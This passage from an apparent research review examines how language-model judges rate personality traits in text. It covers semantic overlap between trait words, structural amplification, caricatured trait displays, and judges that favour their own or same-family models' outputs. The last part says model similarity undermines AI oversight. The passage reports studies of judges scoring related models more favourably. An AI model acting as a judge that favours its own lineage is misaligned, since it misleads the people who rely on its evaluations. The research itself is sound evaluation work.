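Even this modest claim needs evidence about who perceives the trait. Agreement between Gemini and a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranged from 0.50 for agreeableness to 0.90 for neuroticism, but the paper acknowledges that this does not show that people would have the same impressions. Human ratings would be the right criterion here because the claim is about how readers perceive a text.

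## What language models know about traits from words alone

Anyone who speaks English would guess that a punctual colleague is also reliable, even with no experience of colleagues, because the words overlap in meaning. We don't call people reliable if they are always late. A language model can learn a great deal about traits in this way. During pretraining it learns to predict what follows "she is kind and", which writers continue with "generous" far more often than with "ruthless". Novels and obituaries also link traits to each other, and psychology textbooks state which ones correlate. A model can learn from these texts which traits people mention together, but this doesn't establish whether the corresponding behaviours occur together in the same person.

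### The systematic distortion hypothesis

From the 1960s onwards, the anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that when observers rate others from memory, the correlations between the ratings reflect similarity of meaning between the trait words more than what the observers saw. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, criticise this claim, known as the systematic distortion hypothesis, but set out the evidence for it in detail.

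In the seven studies that Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed, observers recorded people's behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. Researchers also collected judgements of how similar the behaviour categories were in meaning. The pattern of correlations in the memory ratings closely matched the pattern of similarities in meaning, with an average correlation of 0.75. The pattern in the immediate records correlated at only 0.26 with the similarities in meaning and about 0.25 with the pattern in the memory ratings.

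One set of data came from Newcomb's 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp. The correlation between loud expressions of delight or disapproval and talking a lot at the table was 0.08 in the immediate records and 0.92 in the later ratings. Shweder and D'Andrade accepted that the boys might differ in stable ways, but doubted that these differences were organised into the traits that the ratings seemed to show.

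Block, Weiss and Thorne objected in 1979 that counts of behaviour are a poor measure of complex psychological concepts. Romer and Revelle pointed out more specifically that observers in these studies usually ticked only the category that best described what they saw. If an observer ticks "dominant" for an outburst, "extraverted" gets no tick, so two closely related categories look unrelated or even opposed. When the same observers later rate people from memory, they score every category. The two methods would therefore produce different correlations even if nobody's memory was distorted.

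To demonstrate this, Romer and Revelle had eight graduate students read 32 sentences about eight invented men, including one that said Rick was self-confident at the meeting. Four students chose which of eight traits best fit each sentence, and the other four scored each sentence on all eight. Everyone then rated the men from memory.

| Average correlation between the patterns | Chose one trait per sentence | Scored all eight traits |
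|---|---|---|
| Immediate record and meaning | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Memory rating and meaning | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Immediate record and memory rating | 0.45 | 0.91 |

The apparent distortion of memory disappeared when the students scored all eight traits from the start. The experiment was very small, its sentences already contained trait words, and each invented man was consistent by design. So it shows that the recording method can make memory look distorted, but not how closely the boys' habits really went together.

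Romer and Revelle's account is more useful for language-model judges, because fading memory explains little when the judge has the text in front of it while scoring. They argue that meaning has its effect when the observer first describes the behaviour. They consider this legitimate, because an act that counts as dominant is partly extraverted by definition. But it also means that five high scores for one reply may be a single observation described in five ways.

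The wording of the scale may matter too. In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade distinguish verbs that describe behaviour from adjectives that describe traits, and hypothesise that similarity of meaning does not affect ratings made with the verbs. If this held for models, it would be safer to have them grade whether a reply checks the customer's order number than whether it is conscientious.

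### How well models know which traits go together

If the structure of traits is largely available in text, a system that has only read text should be able to predict how people's questionnaire answers correlate. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 249 pairs of questionnaire items, such as "I am an extraordinary person" and "I am easily discouraged". The study compared the actual correlations in a large personality survey with predictions from 254 laypeople, 272 academics and graduate students in psychology or behavioural science, and two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

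Laypeople's predictions were off by an average of 0.29 and experts' by 0.20, compared with 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Claude. GPT-4o had a lower average error than about 96% of the laypeople and 70% of the experts. Claude did better than essentially all of the laypeople and 95% of the experts.

People did much better as a group. Schoenegger and colleagues took the median of the human predictions for each pair, which cancels out many individual errors. The experts' medians correlated with the true values at 0.90 and the laypeople's at 0.88, compared with 0.78 and 0.80 for the models. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models have a better sense of how large such correlations usually are, and that groups of people are better at telling which pairs are more strongly related. Most of the laypeople had presumably never seen the data and relied on ordinary knowledge of people and of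 English.

The test does not separate those two kinds of knowledge. The true correlations are between self-reports, so they reflect any effects that similarity of meaning and flattering self-description had on people's answers. Schoenegger and colleagues note that AI systems may be predicting these biases along with the traits. That helps if the aim is to predict questionnaire data, but it makes the result weak evidence that a model knows how behaviours correlate.

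Geng and colleagues found a match between Qwen's trait directions and people's impressions of fictional characters. This finding has a similar limitation, since neither the directions nor the impressions involve the behaviour of real people. The match does show that the structure is present in the model's internal activity as well as in its answers.

Two axes account for 59% of the variation among the model's trait directions. One runs roughly from ignorant, lazy and vague to knowledgeable, diligent and precise, and the other from cold and cruel to warm and kind. Psychologists found two very similar axes in human impressions in 1968. Geng and colleagues conclude that this structure is latent in language.

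Part of the structure may have come from a second model, however. Qwen wrote up to 150 answers for each pole of a trait, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1-mini scored above 70 or below 30 out of 100. The directions therefore reflect text in which another model had already detected the trait. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 73% of a sample of 100 answers, about as often as they agreed with each other (76%). Making the filter stricter hardly changed the structure, but the researchers could not check what the structure would have been without a filter.

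Models may also know the questionnaires themselves. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory. They asked for three kinds of knowledge:

- The exact wording of an item, given its number. Models did badly. Their answers differed from the real item by almost twice its length on average, partly because some models paraphrased or refused.
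- A missing keyword, as in "I see myself as someone who is ___". Models supplied the right word 41% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.
- The trait that an item measures. The average score was 0.95 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and wrongly assigned ones.

The researchers call all of this contamination, meaning that test material was in the training data. The last result doesn't require memory, because anyone who knows what agreeableness means can assign "is helpful and unselfish with others" to it, and the study didn't test newly written items for comparison. The keywords are better evidence of memorisation, because many words would fit the gap.

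Where a model's knowledge of traits came from makes little difference when it acts as a judge. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in *PERSONA*, scored 0.98 at matching the Big Five Inventory's items to their traits and made no errors in converting answers to points, including for items where agreement lowers the score. It can therefore easily tell which trait an item is meant to measure when it reads a reply that resembles that item. Several newer models could also choose the answer that would produce a requested score, and GPT-5 did this without error on the Big Five Inventory.

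### Structural amplification

Models do not only reproduce the human pattern of correlations. They also make the correlations stronger, an effect that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, call structural amplification. They had data from 816 people in China who had completed a 20-item Big Five questionnaire and nine others, on subjects such as anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. For each person, a model saw only the 20 Big Five answers and had to predict the answers to everything else. The researchers then calculated how strongly the scales correlated in the model's predictions and in the real answers, and fitted a straight line:

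correlation in the model's predictions ≈ k × correlation in the human data

For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the slope k was 1.42, so two scales that correlated at 0.30 in people would typically correlate at about 0.43 in the model's predictions. The fit, R², was 0.92, meaning the line accounted for 92% of the variation in the model's correlations. The model had the pattern almost right, including which relationships are negative and which are strong, but it made nearly all of them too strong. Every model in the study had a slope above 1, including GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which now have successors.

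Similar wording alone could not explain this. Liu and colleagues built a predictor that used only the semantic similarity between items. It had a slope of 0.99 and a fit of 0.52, so it captured about half of the variation in the pattern and did not amplify it. The language models had evidently learned more about traits than which items sound alike, though they could have learned it from published psychology.

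Liu and colleagues explain the amplification as the removal of noise. People misread questions and answer carelessly, which weakens the correlations between their answers. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r / √(α₁ × α₂)

Here α is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly the items on a scale correlate with one another. The human answers had an average alpha of 0.75, so the correction raises a correlation of 0.30 to about 0.40, close to the model's 0.43. With the human correlations corrected, the slopes of all the models were close to 1.0. On this reading, the models describe how traits would correlate if people filled in questionnaires perfectly.

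This explanation is reasonable but probably incomplete. The researchers corrected only the human side, although the models' answers were not perfectly consistent either, with an average alpha of 0.87. Correcting both sides using these averages would leave a slope of about 1.2. The correction also removes only random error, so self-flattery remains in the "perfect" correlations.

Some amplification would occur even without any conception of personality. Suppose that two scales each correlate at 0.6 with neuroticism and have nothing else in common. In people, the scales will correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A predictor given only the neuroticism score must use it for both predictions, so they will correlate at 1. Real people differ in many ways that 20 answers don't reveal, and the predictions leave out those differences. Consistent with this, a plain linear regression in the same study had a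 slope as high as 1.55, which fell to 1.12 as the researchers added random noise to its predictions. Amplification is therefore not proof of a stereotype, since we should expect it from any system that infers a whole personality from a little information, including a judge given only one short reply.

Liu and colleagues see amplification as useful. Across models, steeper slopes were closely associated with more accurate predictions of individual people's scores (R² = 0.95). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a slope of 1.62 and an average correlation of 0.44 with the real scores, compared with 1.41 and 0.37 for Gemini. This is good evidence that the textbook structure of traits contains real information about how people answer questionnaires. If the structure were merely a prejudice, models that relied on it more heavily should not make better predictions.

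The exaggeration itself may not help. Random noise in a model's predictions lowers both the slope and the accuracy, so less noisy models would do better on both even if exaggeration were useless. The correlation used to measure accuracy also ignores whether predictions are too extreme. In addition, the models were predicting more self-reports, which can differ from behaviour.

### A tidy, polite reply

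Suppose a customer tells a chat model that a parcel has gone missing. The model thanks the customer, apologises, and lists three steps to take in a sensible order. On a scale of 1 to 5, a judge gives the reply a 5 for each of conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability.

| Trait | What the reply contains | What the judge infers about the author |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | Three steps in a sensible order | It checks facts and finishes what it starts |
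| Agreeableness | Thanks and an apology | It helps and makes concessions when this is costly |
| Emotional stability | No angry or anxious words | It stays calm under pressure |

The evidence for emotional stability is the weakest, because nobody had put the model under pressure. The judge may have inferred it largely from the other two traits. In *PERSONA*, "calm" and "dependable" were among the traits with similar directions. A reply that is both precise and kind is also at the favourable end of both axes that Geng and colleagues found.

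A judge may also score from an overall impression. Liu and colleagues examined the written reasoning of models that work through a problem before answering. The models first summarised the person, for instance as sensitive and prone to worry, and then used the summary to predict the answers. Claude's predictions were nearly as accurate from the summary alone (0.40) as from the original 20 answers (0.44). A judge that summarised our reply as the work of a competent, considerate professional could give three high scores without looking for separate evidence of each trait.

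Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, list five reasons why such scores can rise together. Two concern the author. The traits may have a common cause, or one may influence another. Chat models could well have a common cause of this kind, since developers train them to be orderly, polite and calm all at once. The other three reasons concern the judge:

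- *Shared meaning.* Two scales may refer to the same behaviour, as "punctual" and "reliable" both do to arriving on time. An apology might count as considerate and as composed.
- *Attitude.* The judge's general liking for the author may raise every favourable score, which psychologists call a halo effect.
- *Response style.* Some judges prefer high numbers whatever the question. This produces correlations only when researchers combine scores from different judges.

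The size of a halo effect is easy to calculate if it is the only link between two scores. With standardised variables, the correlation is the product of the weights that the judge's overall impression has on each score. With invented weights of 0.7 for conscientiousness, 0.8 for agreeableness and 0.6 for emotional stability, the scores would correlate at between 0.42 and 0.56 even if the traits were unrelated in the writers being judged. Human halo effects can be large enough to change a study's conclusions. Schimmack and Oishi (2020), in *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality*, found a strong halo effect in Americans' Big Five ratings that distorted comparisons with Japan. After they corrected for it, the Japanese respondents came out more conscientious, less neurotic and less agreeable than the Americans.

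Inferring one trait from another can be reasonable. If conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated at 0.3 in some population, and we knew only that a person was one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness, our best guess would put them 0.3 standard deviations above average in agreeableness. That correlation is far too weak to justify a judge giving top marks for both. It would also come from data on people, and we can't assume it holds for language models.

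Researchers can find out how much a judge infers by changing one feature of the reply at a time. They could turn the numbered list into equally clear sentences and leave the thanks, the apology and the advice unchanged. The reply would be just as kind and calm, so if the scores for agreeableness and emotional stability fell, the judge must have based them partly on the layout. Scrambling the steps would be a worse test, because a confusing reply is also less helpful, and helpfulness is part of agreeableness.

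## Exaggerated trait displays and the judges that score them

A caricature is a stereotyped display that is stronger or more uniform than the writing of people who have the trait. If a model told to be outgoing fills every reply with jokes and exclamation marks, a judge will easily recognise extraversion, although few outgoing people write like that. Caricature has three properties that researchers can measure:

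- *Intensity.* The cues are more frequent than in text by people with the trait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outgoing people use four exclamation marks per page, with a standard deviation of two. A model that uses ten is three standard deviations too high.
- *Uniformity.* Texts written to show the trait differ less from one another than texts by different people who have it.
- *Misplacement.* The cues turn up where people with the trait would drop them, such as a joke in a letter of condolence.

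All three require a comparison with human writing.

### How CoMPosT measured caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, proposed a measure of caricature that needs no human text. They studied social groups rather than personality traits, and their scores are out of date because OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4, the model they tested. GPT-4 wrote forum comments and interview answers as one of 15 personas, such as a conservative or an 80-year-old. Cheng and colleagues counted a text as a caricature if it showed both individuation and exaggeration.

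Individuation means that a persona's texts can be told apart from those of an unspecified "person". The researchers generated 100 texts by each of the two on the same topic. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a classifier to distinguish the two sets. The individuation score is the classifier's accuracy on texts held back from training, where 0.5 is chance. Every persona averaged above 0.5, and above 0.95 in the interviews. A high score does not by itself show caricature, since conservatives and liberals do say different things about some topics.

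To measure exaggeration, the researchers also had GPT-4 write as the persona with no topic. They found the words that distinguish these texts from those on the topic with no persona, and used them to define an axis V running from topic to persona. The score shows how far along this axis a text lies:

exaggeration = [cos(S_pt, V) − cos(S_t, V)] / [cos(S_p, V) − cos(S_t, V)]

Here cos is the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and the axis. S_pt is the set of texts prompted with both a persona and a topic, S_t with only the topic, and S_p with only the persona. A score of 0 means the text reads like anyone's comment on the topic, and 1 means it reads as if the prompt had named no topic. When GPT-4 wrote about computers as a nonbinary person, for example, it wrote mostly about identity. General topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones. In the forum comments,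 the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores.

The score comes closest to measuring misplacement, and researchers could apply it to traits by replacing "a nonbinary person" with "an extravert". But GPT-4 wrote the texts at both ends of the axis, so the score measures how far a text moves towards GPT-4's own idea of the group, which may or may not be further than real members go. The score can also miss stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, although one of the comments it wrote without a set topic was a delighted review of a vacuum cleaner. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of people, still includes both scores as a benchmark task.

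*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) compares simulated voters with real ones from the American National Election Studies survey. Simulated voters given full political descriptions had a larger gap than real voters between their feelings about the two parties. Removing the part of the description about hostility between the parties brought the gap down to the human level, and removing more took it below. So the prompt can determine whether a model exaggerates at all. Even after the removal, the simulated voters still attributed every good trait to their own party and every bad one to the other.

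### Word counts, uniformity and context

In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) gave GPT-3.5 one of two personality profiles and asked it for an 800-word personal story. The "creative" profile was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the "analytical" profile was the opposite on all five traits. A simple classifier that saw only LIWC word counts identified the right profile for 98.5% of the stories.

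Human writing is unlikely to allow anything similar, because the cues in it are so weak. If two groups are equally large and their scores are normally distributed, the best possible accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where d is the distance between the group averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose we compare people who are 1.5 standard deviations above average on all five traits with people equally far below. Word categories explain about 5% of the variance in a self-reported trait, which gives a d of about 0.70 per trait. If the evidence from the five traits is independent, the total is √5 × 0.70, or about 1.56, and the accuracy is 78%. An accuracy of 98.5% requires a d of about 4.3.

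Such a large d can come from intense cues or from very uniform texts, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Uniformity probably contributed a lot here, because every story in a group came from the same model with the same profile. Some stories also stated their profile outright, against instructions, with phrases such as "as an extrovert, I am". The separation was fragile, since accuracy fell to 66% when each agent wrote its story in response to one by an agent with the other profile. The stories also didn't match their profiles on all five traits. The creative profile was supposed to be neurotic, but its stories contained more positive emotion words and fewer negative ones than the analytical stories.

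Newer models also make personas unusually easy to identify. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the attributes in the prompt explained 19% of the variance in real people's survey answers, compared with 70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini. On some questions, the models' answers still varied more than the human ones. A model can exaggerate the differences between personas enough to make the total variation look normal, so researchers need to measure how similar the texts written for the same persona are. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same combination of variety across social groups and sameness within them.

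A similar result holds for longer prose. In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 turn the questionnaire scores of 290 people into detailed descriptions. GPT-4.1 then wrote a life story from each description, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated the original scores from the story alone. The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.75 on average, compared with 0.37 to 0.53 in the studies of people's own words that Wigler and colleagues cite. They warn that the figures are not directly comparable, because the model was writing from the scores, whereas people write for other reasons. That difference is also why a model's text may display a trait more plainly than human text does. Other language models rated ten features in both the stories and the participants' real conversations. Nine of them, including humour and warmth, correlated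 between the two, so the stories weren't purely stereotypes.

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026) provides the best evidence of misplaced trait displays. The study put agents with trait prompts into small talk, an angry dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with somebody in distress. In all four, highly agreeable agents scored between 10.3 and 10.4 on LIWC's category of positive emotion words, and disagreeable agents scored 4.6 or 4.7. People are unlikely to be as cheerful in a refund dispute as when discussing their hobbies, but the study has no human conversations for comparison. The figures are also so constant that they should be replicated. Scores from a model judge that was given the situation showed weaker trait differences in the dispute and in the conversation with the distressed person,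 so they did not simply follow these word counts.

### Models that miss the assigned level

Models do not always exaggerate. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) asked four models, all now outdated (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B), to write at one of five levels of a single trait. A GPT-4o classifier found no markers of the trait in nearly half of the neuroticism texts. Most of the models sounded emotionally stable even when prompted for high neuroticism. GPT-3.5 often sounded extraverted when prompted for introversion, while Claude 3 Haiku leaned towards introversion whatever the prompt. When a model missed a middle level, the text nearly always came out as high or low, which is a form of exaggeration.

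The result for neuroticism is less certain than it looks because the classifier agreed least with human annotators on this trait, with an average error of 1.77 points on a scale from −2 to +2. People may have seen neuroticism in some of the texts where the classifier found none.

Other work finds that models tend towards one agreeable profile. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models asked to create personas with maximum neuroticism or psychoticism toned down both traits. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used trained predictors to compare people's traits with those suggested by a model's version of their texts. The model's versions suggested authors who were less extraverted (d = 0.52) and slightly more agreeable (0.27) and open (0.21).

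The strength of this pull varies. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, neuroticism was one of the two traits that responded most clearly to instructions with GPT-5.2, though only a model judge scored the result. Steering can also overcome the pull. Feng and colleagues obtained scores of 4.80 out of 5 for "careless" and 4.75 for "antagonistic", close to their average of 4.80 for all the poles, even though developers normally train models to avoid both traits. Whether a model exaggerates therefore depends on the trait, the model and how researchers bring the trait out.

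### Trait scores and naturalness

Researchers can use steering to strengthen a trait display and see how the judge responds. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026), the judge's trait scores rose steadily with steering strength. The analysis excluded settings that raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, by more than 50%. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths up to the point where the text became incoherent. Automated trait scores peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. The two results are compatible if stronger displays earn higher scores as long as the text remains readable. A strong display can still be coherent. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) moved trait scores by about 2.1 points on a five-point scale and largely kept fluency above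 4. Fluent text can still be a caricature, so researchers also need to ask people whether it sounds natural.

In *FATE-5* (Cho, Kim and Cheong, 2026), two copies of a model, each with a random Big Five profile, talked for ten turns about a topic chosen to bring out one trait. Three model judges (GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and 59 online workers then chose the speaker who showed more of the trait. Trait accuracy is the share of these choices that were correct, and guessing would give 50%. The raters also scored how human-like and fluent the dialogue was, and Cho and colleagues converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

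FATE-5 is also the name of the method that the paper introduces. It first trains a small network to turn a personality profile into an input for the model. It then trains the model to prefer replies that are both natural and close to the profile, according to a separate judge. Cho and colleagues compared it with plain prompting, with steering, and with two methods that train an extra module to adjust the model, PsychAdapter and DPG. The results for Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, were:

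| Method | Trait accuracy, judges | Naturalness, judges | Trait accuracy, people | Naturalness, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 63.7 | 39.4 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Steering | 77.3 | 2.6 | 78.5 | 20.2 |
| PsychAdapter | 77.0 | 14.7 | 71.2 | 53.6 |
| DPG | 66.7 | 33.8 | 69.9 | 66.2 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3 | 43.0 | 78.7 | 67.8 |

According to the judges, the four older methods trade off trait accuracy against naturalness. Steering and PsychAdapter make the trait easiest to identify and produce the least natural dialogue. FATE-5 comes close to their accuracy and has the highest naturalness, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. But when the researchers doubled FATE-5's weight on matching the profile, trait accuracy rose from 75.3 to 78.7 and naturalness fell from 43.0 to 32.5.

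People agreed with the judges about steering but not about PsychAdapter. The judges identified the right speaker much more often with PsychAdapter than with prompting, while people did so slightly less often. The judges may have relied on cues that people don't associate with the trait. The difference could also be chance, since people saw only ten dialogues per method and the judges saw 100.

Human and judge ratings of naturalness for the same 50 dialogues correlated at 0.84, although the judges gave much lower ratings. These judges can therefore detect unnatural text when prompted to rate naturalness, but most personality studies have judges rate only the trait.

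*FATE-5* doesn't show whether judges reward caricature. If two speakers have extraversion targets of 55 and 60 out of 100, both should sound about average. A method that makes the second speaker wildly outgoing still counts as accurate because it gets the order right. Exaggeration therefore helps on this measure whether the rater is a person or a model. Low naturalness is also ambiguous, because the steered dialogue may have been garbled rather than overacted.

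### The experiment that would settle it

A better test would use versions of the same reply, matched in fluency and content, that range from a subtle to a blatant display of the trait. It would also include replies by people who score high on the trait. Model judges and one group of people would rate the trait, and a second group of people would rate only naturalness.

Judges reward caricature if their scores keep rising after human trait ratings have levelled off and naturalness has started to fall. If the human trait ratings keep rising too, people also reward caricature, and replacing the judges with human readers would not help. If the judges' scores peak near the level of trait display in human replies, the judges penalise exaggeration. A natural reply from a very outgoing person may already get 5 out of 5, so the scale needs room at the top for a caricature to score higher.

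No published study appears to have run this test, though several contain parts of it. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of trait and coherence with those of three human raters. But it compared trait ratings only on highly coherent texts, and coherence ratings only on texts with a strong trait display, so it cannot show how one changes with the other. In *PsyAgent* (2026), people rated trait fidelity, naturalness and fit to the situation separately, which would also cover misplacement. But the study compared dialogues produced with and without the PsyAgent system, not displays of increasing strength.

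Naturalness ratings may miss a caricature because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little experience of. Readers can also notice a stereotype and still think well of the text. In *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) showed 54 laypeople ten descriptions of fictional users written by GPT-4o and ten written by human experts. The participants found GPT-4o's descriptions more stereotyped, but also more informative and consistent. The human replies in the proposed test guard against this because they show how strongly people with the trait display it, whatever readers consider natural.

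## Judging by the same model or the same family

A judge may score a text differently because it is related to the model that wrote it. In the equation for the judge's score this effect is fF, the part specific to a model family. Judge and target can be related in four ways:

- *Same model.* The judge scores its own text. If it gives that text more credit than equally good text by other models, researchers call this self-preference.
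- *Teacher and student.* The target learned from text that the judge wrote.
- *Same family.* Judge and target belong to one model family, as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo do.
- *Functional similarity.* The two models have no common lineage but tend to give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

Nearly all the research on models judging themselves or others in their family is about the quality of answers, not the personality they express. The results don't transfer directly to traits, because a higher score for neuroticism isn't better in the way a higher score for quality is.

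### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that score models trained on the judges' own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model, such as Mistral-7B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged which copy answered new questions better, so no judge scored text it had written itself.

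Let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins according to judge j, where student i learned from judge i. The preference leakage score for a pair of judges is

score = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − Aᵢ) / Aᵢ + (WR(j, j) − Aⱼ) / Aⱼ]

where Aᵢ is the average of student i's win rates under the two judges, and Aⱼ is the same for student j. Suppose each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other's. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth more than that, so the score is 20%.

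Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text:

| Judge's relation to the writer of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself a student of the judge, and reused the same instructions | 19.3% |
| The writer was itself a student of the judge, and used different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judges a student of GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
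| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judges a student of GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

If the two students were equally good, 23.6% would mean that each won about 62% of the comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other's. The preference was almost as strong after a second generation of training.

All five averages come from Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two models that are now outdated, and other pairs gave different results. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with students based on Qwen. A score near zero could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both judges liked the same things and favoured both students equally, because the score depends only on differences between the two judges.

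Li and colleagues attribute the low 2.8% to differences in architecture and training data between the series. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, the judges in that condition, were also weaker models. A judge that chooses partly at random will score lower even if its preferences are the same.

The score depended heavily on how the student learned. It fell to 5.2% when students learned from a teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of its full answers, and to −2.7% when the researchers only put four of the teacher's answers in the prompt. For personality research, the greatest concern is therefore a target trained on the judge's writing, such as a model that learned to express traits from GPT-4's question-and-answer pairs, like those Mao and colleagues generated, and is then scored by GPT-4. Li and colleagues also found more leakage on subjective questions, such as writing tasks,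 than on mathematics, and trait ratings are subjective too.

### Separating favouritism from quality

Text from the judge's own model or family may deserve its high score. On tasks with checkable answers, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of this preference was justified because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

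A judge that cannot answer a question may misjudge any answer to it, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a judge's votes when its own answer is in the comparison with its votes when another model's answer takes that place. With this control, only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant.

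Most tasks have no checkable answer, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to control for quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. The same nine models then scored all the answers. In simplified form, the regression is

judge score = leniency + β × human score + γ × own text + λ × family text + error

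"Own text" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise. "Family text" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it and 0 otherwise. So γ is the extra credit a judge gives its own answers, and λ is the extra credit it gives answers from other models in its family, when the human score is the same.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own text, and GPT and Claude judges favoured text from their own families. Llama and Mistral judges did not favour their families, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own text. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0, but large enough to reorder closely matched models. Any real difference in quality that the annotators missed could inflate γ or λ, the estimates of this favouritism. But all three annotators agreed 81% of the time, and the results were similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues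 replaced the human ratings with scores from an unrelated model family.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily researchers can confuse quality with favouritism. In the study, four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judged every pairing of the four families' answers, and no judge saw its own text. The obvious way to measure favouritism is to compare how often a judge picks its own family's answers with how often it picks the others', counting each tie as half a win. This measure correlated at 0.95 with the overall strength of each family's answers. It made Qwen look very biased and Yi impartial, mostly because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

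Awuni and colleagues instead keep the answers fixed and change the judge:

family lift = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other judges

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of its support, close to an even split, but the other judges gave them only 42.1%. In all four families, judges supported their own family's answers more than other judges did, by between 3.4 percentage points (Llama) and 8.4 (Gemma). Human choices on 248 pairs of answers did not explain the effect. When the researchers added those choices to their statistical model, the same-family coefficient rose from 0.370 to 0.382.

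Two other studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) uses medical questions and also keeps the answer fixed. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that only eight of 20 models favoured themselves, while nine favoured the other models and three were close to neutral.

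Yang and colleagues looked only at pairs of equally good answers. For each judge, they calculated how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when both were by other models. The result ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which answers were equally good, and their scores correlated at only 0.66. If they undervalue LongCat's answers, some pairs rated equal will contain a better answer by LongCat, and LongCat will seem to favour itself when it correctly chooses that answer. The opposite results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to differences between the models or between the methods used to test them.

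### Similarity without a common lineage

Developers' names are only a rough guide to how similar two models are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures similarity directly from answers to multiple-choice questions, with a statistic called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For observed agreement, the researchers multiply the probabilities that the two models assign to each option, add up the products, and average over all questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has k options, and the models give the right answer average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, it is

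expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

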